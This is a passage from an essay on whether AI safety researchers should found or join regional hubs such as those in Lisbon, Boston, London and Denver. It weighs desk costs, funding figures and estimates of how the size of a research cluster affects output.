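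Founders are scarce even in the Bay Area. When Austin suggested a workspace in San Francisco, people agreed it made sense and hoped "somebody else" would do it. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes sending experienced founders for three to six months to cities without a hub. A local person would own the new organisation from the start, and the founder would keep advising it after leaving. The post's author started a hub in Lisbon as an outsider and found that interested people were already there but had nowhere to go. Singapore's hub also has a foreign founder.

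One reader doubted the plan because a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and thought existing advisers could support more groups from a distance. That would take less of a founder's time. Outsiders have started hubs in Lisbon and Singapore, but we can't tell from two successes how often such attempts fail. The author would consider the programme worthwhile even if only half of the new hubs survived.

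One of the proposal's measures of success is that at least five people from each city get into further fellowships or jobs, but meeting this target wouldn't necessarily help the field. Most fellowships turn away the great majority of applicants, so a place for someone from Lisbon is usually a place that someone from elsewhere doesn't get. The field gains only if the person from Lisbon is better than the person they displace, or if the programme grows.

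Before signing a lease, a founder can ask who would use the office, which partly solves the problem of having to build a workspace and a community together. Topaz and Covarrubias (2025), in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, did this for an office next to Harvard with 36 dedicated desks. They asked for expressions of interest from local people and anyone willing to move, and said their decision would depend partly on the response. Asking takes little effort, but people may say they want a desk and then not use it.

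Whether a hub is too expensive also depends largely on how many people use it. Open Philanthropy once gave LISA £640,000 over two years, separate from the larger 2025 grant, and Mox asked donors for $450,000 for 2026. If a Denver hub needed $450,000 a year and had 30 users, that would be $15,000 each, far less than the $100,000 a year the foundation saves by not hiring in Berkeley. With only five users, it would be $90,000 each, nearly all of the saving. Five people would do better to rent ordinary desks. Even in San Francisco, Mox charges $800 a month for a desk, or $9,600 a year.

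Drawing people away from existing hubs seems less worrying when we count the movers separately from the colleagues they leave behind. Suppose ten researchers move from the Bay Area's cluster of 600 to Denver's cluster of 30. At an elasticity of 0.0588, their old colleagues together complete about 0.7 fewer projects a year, their new colleagues about 0.5 more, and the movers about 1.8 fewer. The net loss is therefore mostly the movers' own, and it doesn't arise for people who would have stayed in Denver anyway.

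A reader of the LessWrong essay asked when a new hub should open. The reader thought one in Boston was long overdue, but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. Wiebe's near-zero elasticity for the smallest clusters gives some support for waiting, though waiting could mean a community never forms.

### A second hub or a lone researcher

A researcher sent to London doesn't need anyone to found a hub, because the city already has large AI companies, government testers, training programmes and a shared workspace, which a new city would need years to build. The London hub is also growing. According to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), LISA has outgrown its offices and agreed to rent six floors, totalling 82,000 square feet, and expects to move in in 2027. The new space is about four times the size of the San Francisco workspace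 that Austin described.

On salaries alone, London is also cheaper. Anthropic's stipend for fellows is about 28% higher in Berkeley than in London. In the table of break-even premiums, Berkeley's larger cluster makes up for a 28% premium only at an elasticity of 0.219. Computing power costs about the same in both cities, so including it in the budget would shrink the percentage premium and shift the comparison in Berkeley's favor.

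London's advantage may not last. Constantin reports that AI companies leased 565,000 square feet there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. British startups now have to compete with them for staff, and safety organisations hire many of the same people. As the companies grow, London may offer more influence on AI developers but also become as expensive for a nonprofit as the Bay Area.

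A lone researcher in Denver has none of London's advantages and has to find substitutes, most obviously visits. *Do you love Berkeley or do you just love Lighthaven*, an essay about the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, describes people who move to Berkeley after a wonderful conference at Lighthaven, a venue there. They then discover that about half the people they met live elsewhere. The essay is more about friendship than research, but a researcher who mainly values conferences could make the same mistake.

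Constellation's visiting fellowship would let a researcher from Denver spend up to a quarter of their time in Berkeley. If the benefits of a hub end when the researcher goes home, those visits would recover about a quarter of the output lost by working alone. They would recover more if the researcher kept exchanging drafts and advice with people they met there, as the author in Sheffield would expect. A senior researcher with an established network could probably manage this way. For a junior researcher without one, London or Toronto would be a much safer alternative to Berkeley than working alone in Denver.
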